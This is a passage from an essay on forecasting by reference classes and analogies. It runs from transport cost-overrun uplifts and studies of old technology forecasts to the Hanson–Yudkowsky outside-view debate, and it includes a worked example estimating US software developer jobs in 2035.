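Planners using this method choose a class of past projects, collect the difference between estimated and actual cost for each one, and decide where the new project belongs in the resulting distribution. Suppose they estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million. In figures prepared for British planners in 2004, half of comparable road projects had gone over their estimates by 15 percent or less, and 80 percent by 32 percent or less. Planners who accept an even chance of going over budget should therefore ask for £115 million,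 or £132 million to reduce that chance to 20 percent.

In Britain, the average cost overrun on major projects fell from 38 to 5 percent after the government introduced reference class forecasting. This is good evidence that the budgets became more realistic. It doesn't show that the projects got cheaper, because a road that costs £130 million is 30 percent over a budget of £100 million but within a budget of £132 million. Other changes in the same years may also have reduced the overruns.

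The forecast depends heavily on the choice of class. For a metro line, the British planners' allowance at the 80 percent level was 57 percent, so the same £100 million estimate would become £157 million. Official guidance quoted in an Oxford Global Project briefing on the Edinburgh tram says that a class normally needs at least ten projects. It also says that placing the new project within the class is partly intuitive and "therefore liable to optimism bias." The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* describes how consultants later added more projects to each class.

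Transport planners can therefore draw on many similar projects, all measured in the same way. A forecaster predicting how AI will affect an occupation has only a few loosely similar cases to compare, such as horses, bank tellers and letters.

### How old technology forecasts turned out

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool compared what people had predicted for the telephone, from its invention in 1876 until about the Second World War, with what happened. He found that the best forecasters combined technical knowledge with an understanding of the market.

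Two early predictions about the telephone show how the choice of analogy can shape a forecast. In 1879 William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. This replacement analogy limited the telephone to the messages that boys already carried. A year earlier, Alexander Graham Bell had written to investors comparing a telephone network to a city's gas and water pipes, with mains under the streets and branches to each house and shop. His analogy described how a network could reach everyone and what people might pay for.

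We know about Bell's prediction partly because he succeeded, so it may look better than it should. Historians have much more reason to keep a letter to the first investors in the telephone than equally confident letters from inventors whose companies failed. Absurd predictions also survive because people enjoy repeating them, so the record probably has too few dull ones. Bell also had the chance to make his forecast come true by building the network.

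Larger collections include more ordinary predictions. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with the outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the specific subject didn't help at all. People who predicted that things would stay the same did about as well as people who predicted change.

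Wise also found that people were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself. This counts against replacement analogies, which are nearly always about effects. Pool's evidence suggests that this is partly because forecasting effects requires some knowledge of what customers will want as well as what engineers can build.

Wise could still study only predictions that somebody had preserved. One way around this is to score a complete list of predictions published in advance. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reports in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* that judges rated fewer than half of them good and timely, a poor result for innovations considered very likely.

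Accuracy varied widely by field. Forecasts about computers and communication did best, perhaps because computing improved so steadily that extending the trend worked. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later evaluated the rest of the book, considered Albright's method reasonable enough that repeating it would add little.

According to the National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a forecast doesn't have to be accurate to be successful. For example, a warning may lead people to prevent what it predicts. But someone choosing between two forecasters still needs to know which one is usually right.

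### Picking the comparison that suits you

The main objection to all these methods is that people can choose the reference class that gives the answer they want. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can group it with spreadsheets and cash machines, someone who thinks it will end most jobs can group it with tractors, and both can claim to be taking the outside view.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether the effects of advanced AI could be forecast from past events. Hanson based his forecast on the few earlier jumps in economic growth, chiefly the arrival of farming and of industry. He estimated that if the next jump were like those, the world economy might go from doubling every 15 years or so to doubling in weeks or months. Yudkowsky replied that AI able to improve its own intelligence would work differently from any of the earlier jumps.

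Yudkowsky's *The Outside View's Domain* accepts the outside view for homework and software projects, where each new case is much like the old ones, but not for a drastic break with the past that has two precedents at most. It illustrates this with an invented dialogue in which Plato observes that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, and concludes that life must likewise come from death. When his companion Phaecrinon objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of pointing out differences to avoid an obvious generalization, when research has shown that the outside view predicts better. That research covered tasks such as students finishing their homework, and measured how long they took.

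People who agree with Hanson can answer that nearly everyone thinks their own case is special. The private-equity investors had studied their deal closely and were probably still far too optimistic. Reasoning from how a technology works has a mixed record too. For example, Hinton knew as much as anyone about the AI that reads medical scans, but he misjudged what would happen to radiologists.

Yudkowsky expected the outside view to lose its advantage gradually as the new case became less like the old ones. Nikolopoulos and colleagues found that experts whose analogies had high similarity ratings did better on average than those whose analogies had middling ones. This fits what Yudkowsky expected, but the study had only 20 experts answering five questions and did not cover cases as unusual as the ones he had in mind.

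Neither of them has a rule that picks the right class, and I doubt there is one. But a forecaster can make cheating harder by letting an opponent add cases to the list, or by keeping a case only if someone can state what caused its outcome and why the same cause might operate now. The second test is close to what Bartha's model requires of any analogy. The forecaster can also show how much the answer changes with the cases. If several reasonable classes give similar answers, the choice hardly matters. Otherwise, readers should see how wide the disagreement is.

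### A short procedure

The following steps combine these answers with structured analogies. Nobody has tested this particular combination.

1. State the question, the date and who will measure the answer.
2. List several cases, including some that point the other way.
3. Write down what caused the outcome in each case.
4. List the differences that could break that cause in the new case.
5. Record every outcome as a number before making a forecast.
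6. Check the forecast against the five assumptions of a replacement analogy.
7. Name what would change the forecast, and when to look for it.

Ideally, the person rating how similar the cases are would not know how they ended. This is nearly impossible with famous cases such as the replacement of horses, which is a good reason to include some obscure ones.

### How many software developers in 2035?

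This example applies the procedure to forecasting how many software developers the Bureau of Labor Statistics will count in the United States in 2035. The count was roughly 1.7 million in the mid-2020s. The example uses horses, bank tellers, factory motors and the post because their figures are already available. Four cases are far too few for a serious forecast, so the example only illustrates the method.

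The table has two rows for bank tellers because cash machines and phones affected them differently. For the factories, hours worked is the best counterpart to the number of developers, since the motors replaced steam engines, not workers. The table converts each change to a ten-year rate and applies it to 1.7 million developers.

| Case | What caused the outcome | Change in ten years | Developers in 2035 |
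|---|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules off farms, 1910–1920 | Engines did nearly all of the work for less | −40% | 1.0 million |
| Bank tellers, 2010–2023 | Phones gave customers less reason to visit a branch | −34% | 1.1 million |
| Factory hours, 1919–1929 | Output grew almost as fast as output per hour | −5% | 1.6 million |
| Bank tellers, 1985–2002 | Branches needed fewer tellers, and banks opened more branches | +3% | 1.75 million |
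| Postal workers, 1980–2000 | Mail grew faster than electronic messages replaced it | +9% | 1.85 million |

Each of these causes could apply to software development. AI might do the developer's whole job, as engines did the horse's. Or customers might get what they need directly from an AI system and stop going to software companies, as bank customers stopped going to branches. If AI only makes software cheaper, companies might order so much more of it that they still need as many developers.

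As with the insurance clerks, that last possibility requires demand to grow as fast as each worker's output. In factories in the 1920s, demand grew slightly more slowly, since output per hour rose by about 73 percent and total output by 64 percent.

These cases also differ from AI in ways that matter. Developers can direct AI, whereas horses couldn't learn to direct engines. Changes in banking law probably helped create the extra branches, and the Postal Service has to deliver to every address whether or not doing so is profitable. The factory figures come from a decade when new laws had cut off immigration and made labor expensive. AI is also improving much faster than engines or cash machines did, which makes the cases with milder effects less reassuring.

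A forecaster now has to decide how much weight to give each case. Here are three ways to divide ten points among them.

| View of AI | Horses | Tellers, phones | Factory hours | Tellers, cash machines | Post | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It does part of the job | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.59 million |
| No view | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.47 million |
| It does nearly all of the job | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.27 million |

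Changing the weights moves the forecast by about 320,000 developers, and changing the years can move it just as much. The number of horses and mules not on farms fell by 86 percent in the 1920s, and using that decade instead of the 1910s lowers the last row from 1.27 million to about 950,000. Using all American horses and mules in the 1910s, whose number hardly changed, raises it to 1.53 million. All three versions use the same weights, so a forecast that compares developers with horses has to specify which horses it uses and at what stage.

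Based on these five cases, a reasonable range is about 0.95 to 1.85 million jobs. The averages in the middle of that range are a bit misleading, because none of the cases ended there. In two, a third or more of the jobs disappeared, and in the other three the number hardly changed or grew a little. I'd therefore forecast either about 1.1 million or about 1.7 million, depending mostly on whether AI takes over the rest of the job.

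The five assumptions help to show where the forecast could go wrong:

- **Same function:** AI can write code, but developers also find out what customers need and take responsibility when a program fails. If those tasks stay with people, the low figure is too low.
- **Same demand:** This is very unlikely to hold, since people will want more software when it costs less. Nobody knows how much more.
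- **Same surroundings:** Companies still organize software work around human teams. Reorganizing it could take years, as it did in factories, and that would delay any fall in jobs.
- **Replacement as a whole unit:** The low figure depends on this assumption, and the high one on its being false.
- **The old thing as the yardstick:** Someone who compares AI with a developer's daily output will miss programs that nobody would have paid a developer to write, such as one that a shop owner uses for an afternoon. These could multiply without creating any jobs for developers.

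A forecaster could check the number of developers in 2029. It should be about 1.4 million if developers are following the horses or the later tellers, and about 1.7 million in the other three cases. A count near 1.4 million would be a reason to give those two analogies more weight, especially if companies were producing more software than before. A count near 1.7 million would be less informative, because teller numbers also held up for decades before they fell. The forecaster would also need to check the bureau's definition, since people who spend their days directing AI systems may no longer have "software developer" as their job title.
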